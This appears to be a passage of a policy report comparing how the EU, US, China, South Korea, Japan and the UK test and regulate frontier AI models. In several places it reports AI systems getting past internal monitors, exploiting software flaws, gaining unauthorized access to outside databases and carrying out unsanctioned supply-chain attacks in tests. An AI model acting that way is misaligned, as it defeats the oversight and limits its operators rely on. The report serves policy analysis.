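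The institute also compared company frameworks with the Code on identifying risks, reducing them and deciding whether to release a model. It listed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Meta has a published framework even though it rejected the Code. A month later, in the institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts graded the same eight companies on their overall safety practices, giving Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or lower.

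These reviews are a useful baseline but weak evidence of compliance in 2026. They date from before California's law took effect and before the EU gained its enforcement powers. They also rely on public documents, which may understate what a company does. For example, a signatory could have sent the AI Office a thorough report and published very little of it.

System cards from 2026 show that some companies go well beyond what state laws require. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives scores for attacks on the model's safeguards and describes cases in which the model got past internal monitors. California law would have allowed a far less detailed summary. But OpenAI chose what to measure, and another company could reasonably publish figures that can't be compared with OpenAI's.

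California has not yet settled how much detail its law requires in companies' frameworks. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), lists this among the choices the state faces as it implements the law. Until the attorney general brings a case or the legislature says more, companies have little to go on except one another's documents.

### Too weak or too heavy?

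The common complaint about the state laws is that they rely too much on trust in companies. Earlier drafts of New York's act included outside audits, but the final version omits them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Ziosi and colleagues support the basic design of California's law but think the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models. They point out that models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases, dangers that were once hypothetical. Their report is hardly hostile to the industry. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

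The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that disclosure is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. OpenAI's replacement of ExploitBench in 2026 supports this argument. Ziosi and colleagues add that published assessments give lawmakers the evidence they need to write better rules later.

This is a strong argument against naming a specific test in law, but a much weaker one against setting any standard for testing. The EU's Code names no benchmark either, yet it requires companies to match attackers' efforts, give testers enough time and test the model without its safeguards. Those requirements do not become obsolete when a model masters a benchmark. The states could adopt similar requirements without writing today's testing methods into law.

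Critics on the other side mostly object to the Code. Meta declined to sign it, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. On testing, this seems overstated. The Act already requires state-of-the-art evaluation and adversarial testing, and the Code arguably makes those requirements clearer by adding specifics such as 20 business days and a list of qualifications. However, the Code's safety chapter uses "appropriate" and "adequate" throughout, and a company cannot be sure in advance how the AI Office will interpret them. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which suggests that for at least one company, the testing rules were not the main burden.

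A better objection is that if the Act's compute threshold stays where it is, smaller companies with unremarkable models will face rules meant for the largest laboratories. In a statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute, the chapter's drafters said they had written it for about five to 15 providers and warned that the threshold might soon stop identifying the most advanced models.

A rough calculation with invented figures shows how testing adds proportionally less to the cost of more expensive models. If ten testers worked on each of the Code's four listed risks for 20 business days, they would do 800 days of work, or about three and a half years of one person's time. At $300,000 a year, that would cost slightly more than $1 million, before any computing costs or outside evaluators. Renting the chips for a training run of 10^25 operations would cost about $11 million at $2 per chip-hour,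 so testing would add roughly a tenth to that bill. For a leading system that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to build, testing would add less than 1%.

The Code eases these requirements for small companies, which may shorten their reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations. A company whose model is clearly behind the frontier can also try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk, which would free it from Article 55. The similarly-safe shortcut helps newcomers less, because a company without an assessed model of its own would need full access to someone else's.

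## Security assessment and filing in China, and the rules of South Korea

In China, officials test and approve a chatbot before the public can use it. Neither the EU nor any American state requires this. Whether a service needs this approval depends on its audience and its possible influence on public opinion, not on compute or dangerous capabilities. South Korea has a compute threshold like California's but doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

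### Which Chinese services need approval

China's rules come from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), its internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in July 2023. They apply to anyone who offers generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there are exempt. A developer can therefore train a very capable model and use it internally, or sell it only abroad, without going through the security assessment and filing process.

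Article 17 requires a security assessment for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress translation, 2023). The phrase comes from older rules for forums, chat groups, livestreams and other services that let people spread opinions or organize. It easily covers a general consumer chatbot, but not a program that writes maintenance notes for a factory's own engineers.

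A company that runs its own model must complete a full filing with the national regulator, while one that connects its product to a model someone else has filed only needs to register with the local office, which doesn't require a security assessment report. By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed the full filing and 955 had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (2026). Ten months earlier, the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

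### From application to filing number

The Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *Guide to Algorithm Filing and Large-Model Filing and Registration* describes the full procedure:

1. The company contacts the provincial internet regulator and receives a filing form.
2. It prepares documents based on the form and the official assessment points.
3. It assesses the service itself, writes up the results and sets up test accounts.
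4. It submits the documents and accounts to the provincial regulator.
5. The provincial regulator reviews the documents and runs its own safety test. If the service fails, the company must correct the documents or adjust the model and apply again. If it passes, the file goes to Beijing.
6. The national regulator reviews the documents and the technology again, then either issues a filing number or makes the company start over.

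The documents include the security assessment report, a description of the training data, the rules for labeling that data, the list of blocked keywords and the company's test questions. The company must provide some test accounts with its extra moderation filters and some without, which lets officials see whether the model itself avoids prohibited content or depends on a filter to catch it.

Filing in China works much like licensing because the regulator can refuse to complete it, although the term suggests that a company only notifies the government. Xie and Zhao (2023), in *Preliminary Analysis of Algorithm Filing and Security Assessment Requirements for Generative AI Services*, call the filing and the security assessment the core regulatory requirements for these services. They also report that a large app store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps in July 2023, shortly before China's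 generative AI measures took effect. The store told developers that their apps lacked the permits required by China's existing rules on synthetic media.

Provincial regulators may contract out some of the testing. The Shanghai internet regulator's *Special Project on Security Assessment of New Internet Technologies and Applications*, a procurement document, requires a contractor to carry out at least 28 assessments of online services, including generative AI, and at least six rounds of support, such as monitoring of services that have already launched. The contractor must supply at least ten people besides the project leader. It also helps the regulator advise companies on their filing documents, so the same firm may guide applicants and assess their products.

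The regulator approved 133 services in September and October 2026, more than two a day. Its notices list only approved services, so outsiders can't tell how many fail or how often companies have to reapply. The pace suggests that a typical review is much narrower than the month of testing envisaged in the EU's Code, although the Chinese reviews are spread across many provinces.

Once a service is running, it must display the name of the model it uses and the filing or registration number. This makes an unapproved service fairly easy to spot.

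### The test in the national standard

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 is the most detailed public account of the assessment. It took effect on November 1, 2025 and succeeded TC260-003, a technical document from 2024. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation of the standard. The drafting organizations included a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, so some developers helped write the test for their own products.

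The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, harming the national image or promoting terrorism, and nine concern discrimination. The other 14 cover commercial violations, harm to people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information. An answer passes if it contains none of these risks.

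| Part of the test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content, checked by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers pass |
| Generated content, checked by software | Same bank | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers pass |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

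Only the 90% rule is in the main text. The other figures are in an appendix marked "for reference", and the whole standard is formally a recommendation. But China Briefing, a business publication, notes that regulators often use such standards to judge compliance with binding laws, so a company that chose a different method would take a risk.

Suppose a company has written 2,400 questions for a new text chatbot. Its reviewers read the answers to a random 1,000 and find a listed risk in 84, so 91.6% pass. Software checks another random 1,000 and flags 97 answers, a pass rate of 90.3%. The model refuses 287 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 95.7%. But it also refuses 18 of the 300 questions it should answer, or 6%. The limit is 5%, so the chatbot fails.

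The company would then have to make the model less cautious and repeat the other tests, since a model that refuses less may produce more prohibited content. The company can't avoid this problem by blocking every political topic, because the questions that the model should answer must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects.

### What the test measures and misses

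The test mainly measures how often a model produces content that Chinese law prohibits or that discriminates against people. The main question bank must have at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks of these kinds, but needs only 20 on each of the other 14 risks. The 300 questions that the model should refuse come from another bank, which only has to cover the same 17 risks.

None of the 31 risks specifically covers helping someone build a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or escaping human control. Instructions for a chemical weapon could well count as endangering national security or as other illegal content, but the test would record only that the answer was bad, not whether it gave a novice any real help. The standard also doesn't require tests in which a model uses tools for hours to break into a network. Nor does it require attempts to bring out hidden abilities, which the EU's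 Code does require.

The scoring also gives every failure the same weight. If 50 questions in a bank of 2,000 covered one risk, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A model that gave a prohibited answer to all 25 would lose 2.5 percentage points, so it could fail three such categories completely and still reach 90% if it did well on the rest. An official with a test account would presumably stop a chatbot that always encouraged subversion. But an average is a poor measure for a danger that can kill many people in one incident, because an attacker may need only one correct answer.

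Some of the standard's other requirements apply earlier in development. Before collecting training data from a source, a company must check a sample and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It must also look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behavior, and fix security flaws in its software. These precautions are useful against sabotage but don't measure how capable the model is.

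A company must have a procedure for repeating its own assessment after important updates, but the standard doesn't define "important". In September and October 2026, there were 133 new filings and only one change to an existing filing. Developers may be filing new versions as new services, or many updates may never reach the regulator. CSET doubts that the stricter parts of the standard are enforceable, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release new versions.

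China's system therefore gives regulators strong control over release, but its test is poorly suited to frontier risks. The EU's Code covers more relevant risks, but EU officials may not see the full results until after release. Chinese regulators could fix much of their system's weakness by adding tests of dangerous capabilities to their review, which already gives them access before launch. The review would still miss models that nobody offers to the Chinese public.

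### Frontier risks and the five grades

Chinese officials and experts are paying more attention to these dangers in non-binding documents. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under the CAC released in September 2025, warns that extremists and terrorists may use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes it as perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that training gives models knowledge with both peaceful and military uses. As a remedy, the framework proposes keeping sensitive material on such weapons out of the training data.

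To address loss of control, the framework recommends that humans keep the final decision at critical stages, and suggests "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations. It also discusses criminals who retrain open-weight models for malicious purposes, but offers little beyond better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

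How much weight to give the document is debatable. It came with an official English translation, so its purpose may have been partly diplomatic. Sheehan and Singer think the main audience is domestic, because the first version led to a plan for technical standards within four months and some of those standards are already in effect. But they expect control of political content to remain the main motive behind China's binding rules. Events since then are consistent with both judgments.

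The framework also introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the level depends on where a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. On July 15, 2026, the standards committee TC260 published a draft standard for applying these levels. Under the draft, a developer or operator grades an application by how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The highest grade decides the overall level, so an application with a low risk of harmful content but a major risk of physical damage would be rated major overall.

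Like the EU's product tiers, this system grades applications rather than models. China Briefing thinks the grades may later determine which applications need stricter filing, assessment or licensing, but the draft attaches no such duties to them. Any change is probably some way off because consultation on the draft runs until September 13, 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method for Cybersecurity Technology*.

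### Chinese penalties and the planned AI law

Article 21 of the 2023 measures refers violations to China's laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress, and the measures set no fines of their own. If those laws have no suitable penalty, regulators can issue a warning, criticize the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. In those cases, they can also suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious.

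Fines under the other laws can be large. China Briefing puts the maximum for mishandling personal information at 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover. An amended Cybersecurity Law has also raised penalties for prohibited content. But losing permission to operate is probably a greater threat to a company whose business is a chatbot. None of these penalties applies to releasing a model solely because it has dangerous capabilities.

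China had no general AI law as of November 4, 2026, according to Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026). The government had dropped one from its 2025 legislative agenda and chosen to proceed through pilots, standards and narrower rules. In July 2026, its economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, promised to speed up the law, according to IT Home's *NDRC to Speed Up Legislative Process for the AI Law* (2026). It repeated the promise on November 3.

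The November announcement included safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Phoenix's *China Fits AI With a "Safety Valve"* (2026) reported that developers and operators would have to manage risks more actively and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. The agency also promised transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out products under relaxed rules. Unlike the 2023 measures, rules for the whole life cycle could apply to a model before anyone offers it to the public. But the agency announced aims rather than legal text, and does not appear to have given a date for a bill.

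### South Korea's safety duties

South Korea already has a general AI law, while China is still planning one. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, places extra safety duties on companies whose AI systems reach 10^26 operations and meet the other criteria in the implementing decree. Under Article 32, these companies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. They must also set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results of this work to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

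The Act itself prescribes no test or pass mark, and developers do not need the ministry's approval before releasing a system. This puts Korea between California and the EU. A Californian developer mainly has to follow and publish its own framework, while a Korean one has a direct duty to assess and reduce risk and must report to a ministry. But the Act lacks detailed rules on testers, time and access like those in the EU Code. The duties may have had little practical effect so far, because the government believed when the law took effect that no existing model met the criteria.

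The rules cover foreign developers whose systems affect the Korean market or users. The larger ones must appoint a representative in Korea, who submits the safety results to the ministry. The decree applies this duty to companies with, for example, annual revenue of more than 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) or an average of at least a million daily users in Korea.

### Korea's separate "high-impact" category

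The Act also regulates "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that may significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed fields. The fields include energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring and loans. This category does not depend on training compute, so even a small model that screens loan applications can be high-impact.

A company must check in advance whether its system is high-impact and can ask the ministry to confirm this. If the system is high-impact, the company must manage its risks, protect users, arrange human supervision and keep records. It must also be able to explain the system's results and the main criteria behind them, as far as technically possible. A bank might therefore have to tell a rejected applicant which factors counted most, and have an employee oversee the system. Like the EU's high-risk rules, these duties address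 errors and unfairness in particular uses. They would do little to reveal whether a model can help with a cyberattack.

### Supervision and fines in Korea

The ministry can investigate suspected violations, demand documents and order a company to stop or correct them. Korea's AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024 within a government-funded research institute, studies risks and develops ways to evaluate models. It supplies technical expertise but doesn't license models, and the ministry keeps the legal powers.

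Companies can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,000) if they fail to tell users about generative or high-impact AI, fail to appoint a required representative, or disobey an order from the ministry. The ministry can therefore fine a developer for neglecting its risk assessment only after it has found the violation and ordered a correction, and the developer has disobeyed.

The government also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines, so none are due before late January 2027. Until then, it planned to investigate only exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of human rights. A grace period makes sense for small companies that are still learning whether their products are high-impact, but it is harder to justify for a developer that can afford 10^26 operations. Even the full fine would be trivial for such a developer. The order to stop or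 correct a violation matters more, because it could interrupt sales and damage the developer's reputation.

### Japan's law without thresholds

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no compute threshold, risk tiers or required tests. It created a national AI strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and asks businesses to cooperate with government policy. The government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance or advice, but the Act sets no fines for ignoring it. Other laws, such as privacy, copyright and criminal law, still apply to AI. This approach avoids thresholds that become outdated and places very little burden on developers. However, the Act gives the government no power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model without testing it.

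## Government testing by voluntary agreement in the United States and United Kingdom

Neither the US federal government nor the United Kingdom has a law requiring developers to submit frontier models for testing before release. Both governments instead test models under voluntary agreements with developers. These agreements let the government examine a powerful model before the public can use it. Developers get an assessment from people who may know more than their own staff about cyberattacks or weapons, and they can fix flaws before customers find them. They also want to stay on good terms with a government that buys their products and can restrict them in other ways.

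### The US testing agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI announced the first US agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The agreements were with the AI Safety Institute, a Biden-era office that the Trump administration later turned into CAISI. CAISI added three more developers in May 2026, and by then it had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the new administration's priorities.

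CAISI evaluates models before and after release and does research with the companies, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by its parent agency, NIST. Developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies can take part in the evaluations. Some tests can run in classified facilities, where officials can use questions about weapons or hacking that they would not show to a company.

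By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. That is about two a month since the first agreements. CAISI cannot order a company to fix the problems it finds, and NIST describes the aim as "voluntary product improvements".

In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented a new executive order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Some officials believed the order gave work CAISI was already doing to a new group.

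By November, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' version of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), describes the center as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. Testers who answer to political staff may find it harder to report that a favored company's model is dangerous.

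### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. Section 2 is mostly about defending American computer systems. For example, it directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. Section 3 created the testing program and gave agencies 60 days to design it.

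Section 3(a) of the order requires agencies to develop a classified process for measuring "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Only cyber abilities count, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer has no guaranteed way to learn in advance whether its model will qualify.

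The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, makes the "determination" and must consult other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. Read literally, the clause lets the director choose the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as also letting the director decide whether a particular model exceeds the threshold. That seems right, because the order names nobody else to do so. The law firm Ropes & Gray considers it significant that this role went to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. Because the criteria are classified, they don't go through the public comment that usually accompanies federal standards.

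Under the voluntary framework in Section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, subject to rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The developer can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", which receive the model early to help protect critical infrastructure.

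The order counts the 30 days back from the release to "other trusted partners", although news reports often describe them as the period before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on October 1, the government could have it from September 1. The order doesn't limit how long the banks may use the model before the public can. Thirty days contain about 21 business days, close to the 20 that the EU's Code of Practice gives as an example of enough testing time.

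The draft that Trump declined to sign in May allowed up to 90 days. He reportedly rejected it after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to a client summary by the lobbying firm BGR. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days, which would have given testers only ten business days. The final version also added the commerce secretary to the officials the agencies must consult. BGR's Sean Cooksey considers the two versions otherwise substantially the same.

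Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit requirement for new models. According to an analysis in the legal journal Just Security, Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement through this order anyway, because the order invokes no statute that would allow it. The clause limits only section 3, so the government can still use other powers, such as export controls, against a model whose release it opposes.

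### The unpublished framework

On August 3, a White House official said the framework had been ready by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. On August 4, officials went through the framework with companies including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, Forlini reported. The officials didn't let anyone scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Scoop* on the lack of incident reporting rules.

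The order classifies only the cyber benchmark and its threshold, but the administration does not plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner listed what outsiders did not know in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

What the public knows about the framework's contents therefore comes from unnamed people familiar with the meetings. The most detailed account is Axios' *Scoop*.

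| Subject | Text of the order | Press reports about the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold for cyber abilities | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, with no clear definition of either |
| Open models | Not mentioned | Excluded, with no restrictions after release |
| Reviewers | The NSA director makes the determination | Various administration officials, with no single office in charge |
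| Security during review | Confidentiality and insider-risk rules, without details | High-security storage, limits on staff access and detailed access logs |
| Trusted partners | The developer and the government choose them together | Unclear who qualifies, or whether foreign governments can |

The reported definition refers to national security risks in general, which is broader than the order's cyber test. It is unclear how the two relate. One source told Axios that the definition amounts to the government telling developers that they know when they are making a new frontier model.

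Excluding open models is a serious gap, because testing before release matters most for weights that nobody can recall once released. The exclusion probably makes little difference for Chinese developers, who would be unlikely to give a model to an American intelligence agency, but it also leaves out any American company that plans to release its weights.

Officials encouraged companies to share models that were as close to release as possible. Tests of a nearly finished model are more reliable, but they leave the company less time to fix any problems the testers find.

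### The reviews so far

The government has not published a list of the models it has reviewed. The best-known cases happened before the framework was finished, so they show how officials acted without settled rules.

On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took both off the market until the company strengthened their security. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news", as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, and OpenAI released the model the next day, 13 days after the preview. Later that month, Google said it had given the government early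 access to Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber.

OpenAI accepted the delay but said such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The government's request affected the date of public release, which section 3 of the order does not regulate.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this a de facto licensing system. It argues that OpenAI could hardly treat the request as optional after just seeing what happened to Anthropic. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but wants Congress to require disclosure and court review of any such restriction. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in June, adding that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a developer had to do to win approval.

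This criticism seems largely fair for the summer of 2026. A formal licensing law would at least set out what standard companies must meet and how they can appeal. While the finished framework stays secret, it is impossible to judge whether it does the same.

### What the UK institute receives and tests

Britain's AI Security Institute has no official threshold like the one in the US order. It depends on developers to give it models, and its access is good. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in July 2026 that the institute already received recent leading models before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. The institute evaluated more than 30 models in its first two years, including some open-source ones, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

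The institute tests for a wider range of dangers than the American order covers. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists tests of cybersecurity, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behavior, the strength of safeguards, and influence on people. The government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) describes the testing team as the largest of any state-backed AI body. The institute's budget is £80 million a year, while worldwide spending on AI exceeds £2 trillion, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

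Unlike CAISI, the AI Security Institute still publishes results, including some that embarrass developers. In late September 2026, less than four weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute reported that the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It later reported that Astra had succeeded against the institute's hardest simulated company network.

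The institute can't demand access to a model, block a release or fine a company, according to a database entry titled *UK AI Safety Institute Has No Enforcement Powers* (2026). If it finds a serious flaw, it can tell the developer and the government, and it can publish the finding. The developer decides whether to delay the release.

Government tests also carry risks, because officials may run highly capable models with few safeguards. The institute has published a report on an AI agent's unsanctioned behavior during one of its cyber tests. In October, it described recent security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained.

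### Britain's debate over a legal duty

The British government planned an AI bill but almost entirely abandoned it in December 2025, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025). UC Today's *Could the UK Tighten AI Regulation?* reported that, after several companies' models broke into outside systems during tests in 2026, Narayan said the government would consider requiring testing by law if existing mechanisms failed.

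Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that by October Narayan was refusing to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". One of his arguments was that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer quoted by Breese thought he was overstating the law, because copyright owners mostly enforce their rights through civil lawsuits. The argument is also irrelevant to testing, because the companies whose models worry Parliament train them abroad.

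On December 6, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal requirement for independent testing of frontier models before release. According to *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026), he argued that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models and that no country could pass such a law alone. Officials also feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

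Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had argued for testing a day earlier. "Released models cannot be recalled," she told the Doha Forum (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*). She wants independent evaluation to become an established requirement for AI models, including open-weight ones, as safety assessment is for aircraft and medicines. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs Parliament's business committee, argues that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

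Byrne makes the stronger argument about jurisdiction. The EU already applies its AI Act to foreign developers that sell there, and Britain could do the same. Reynolds's worry about access is harder to dismiss, because a company could leave Britain out of a launch.

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group cited by Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. The difference is modest given that the EU has binding rules for frontier AI and Britain has none, and other EU laws may explain part of it. But companies might be more willing to skip Britain because it is a smaller market.

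The government has also sought a narrower power. According to Smith, who criticizes the lack of scrutiny, it proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October that would let it inspect AI companies and require them to test their models. Smith thinks the clause could cover a developer if an energy company or data center relied on its model. Such a power would depend on who used the model, so it would not be a general duty to test before release.

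Ministers would rather wait for an international agreement before setting general rules. They plan to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to promote a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, with common technical standards and independent verification. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has kept open the option of introducing protections before those talks finish.

### Speed, secrecy and the lack of compulsion

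Voluntary testing is quick to set up. The US government was reviewing new models within weeks of the June order, whereas the EU took five years from proposing the AI Act to gaining enforcement powers over frontier models. When a test becomes too easy, officials can also replace it without asking a legislature.

Government testing also gives companies access to unusual expertise. The NSA knows how real attackers operate and can build tests from classified knowledge that no private evaluator has. Keeping the benchmark secret is useful because a published set of hacking tasks could help criminals, and a developer that knew the exact threshold could adjust its model to score just below it.

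The government has no such reason to hide the rest of the framework, because publishing how long a review lasts, who can be a trusted partner and how a company can challenge a decision would reveal nothing about hacking. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects to the undisclosed criteria and partners. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published. Open-source developers were largely absent from the August preview. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that critics also warn that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Trusted partners have a similar advantage, because a bank or software company with early access can start using a better model before its competitors.

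The main weakness of voluntary testing is that a developer with poor safeguards can refuse to take part. Even a cooperative developer can withdraw, and British officials fear losing access. This risk gives testers a reason to soften their criticism, although the institute's reports on Astra suggest that it has not done so so far.

The Federation of American Scientists is concerned that if the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. The group proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centers have secure facilities and relevant experience, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

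The proposal would take up part of a short review period. The centers would be more independent of the developers than of the government, since they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could catch technical errors but might hesitate to challenge the NSA's judgment. The federation's other proposal, that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, is easier to carry out and would not reveal how the classified benchmark works.

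## Independent auditors and evaluators inside companies

Frontier developers run most of the tests on their own models and write most of what the public reads about them. Outsiders can check this work by testing a model themselves or by auditing the company. Of the American frontier AI laws, only Illinois's requires an outside audit, starting in 2028. Two pending bills, the federal FRONTIER Act and California's AB 1, would go much further.

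### Testing a model and auditing a company

An evaluator tests a model, while an auditor checks whether the company did what it promised. Suppose a company's safety framework requires 20 attempts at each cyberattack test, with safeguards off, and the head of security's signature before release. An evaluator would run attacks and report how often the model succeeds. An auditor would check for logs of the 20 attempts and for the signature. The company could pass the audit even if the model were dangerous, as long as the framework allowed its release, and a missing signature could cause it to fail even if the model were harmless.

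| What the outsider needs | Evaluator of a model | Auditor of a company |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The model with few safeguards, plus tools, time and computing power | Unredacted records, internal systems and staff |
| Independence | No stake in the launch, and freedom to choose the tests | No stake in the company, and no part in writing its framework |
| Pay | A fee that does not depend on the score | A fee that does not depend on the findings |
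| Confidentiality | Protection for the company's secrets and for the evaluator's own test questions | Protection for the company's secrets and for staff who speak frankly |
| Standard to judge by | A capability threshold, or results from earlier models | The company's framework, or an outside standard |

The access that auditors and evaluators have limits what they can find. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that an outsider who can only send requests and read the answers will miss problems. Access to the weights lets an outsider run stronger attacks and examine more closely why a model behaves as it does. Documents about the model's training help an outsider decide where to look.

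The choice of standard probably matters even more. An auditor who compares a company's conduct with the company's own framework can find broken promises but not weak ones. Judging whether the framework is good enough requires a standard from outside the company. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), a survey of auditors, recommends mandatory independent audits against clearly defined standards and some form of accreditation for auditors.

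### The external evaluators in the EU's Code

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators, rather than auditors, test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to doing their own testing. The evaluators need expertise in the risk they test for, experience in testing models and sound information security. The company must give them adequate access, information and time. It may not store or analyze their test inputs or the model's answers without permission, which helps keep the test questions out of its training data.

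A company can skip outside evaluators for a risk if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. It can also skip them if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, found nobody qualified. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the omission in its report to the AI Office.

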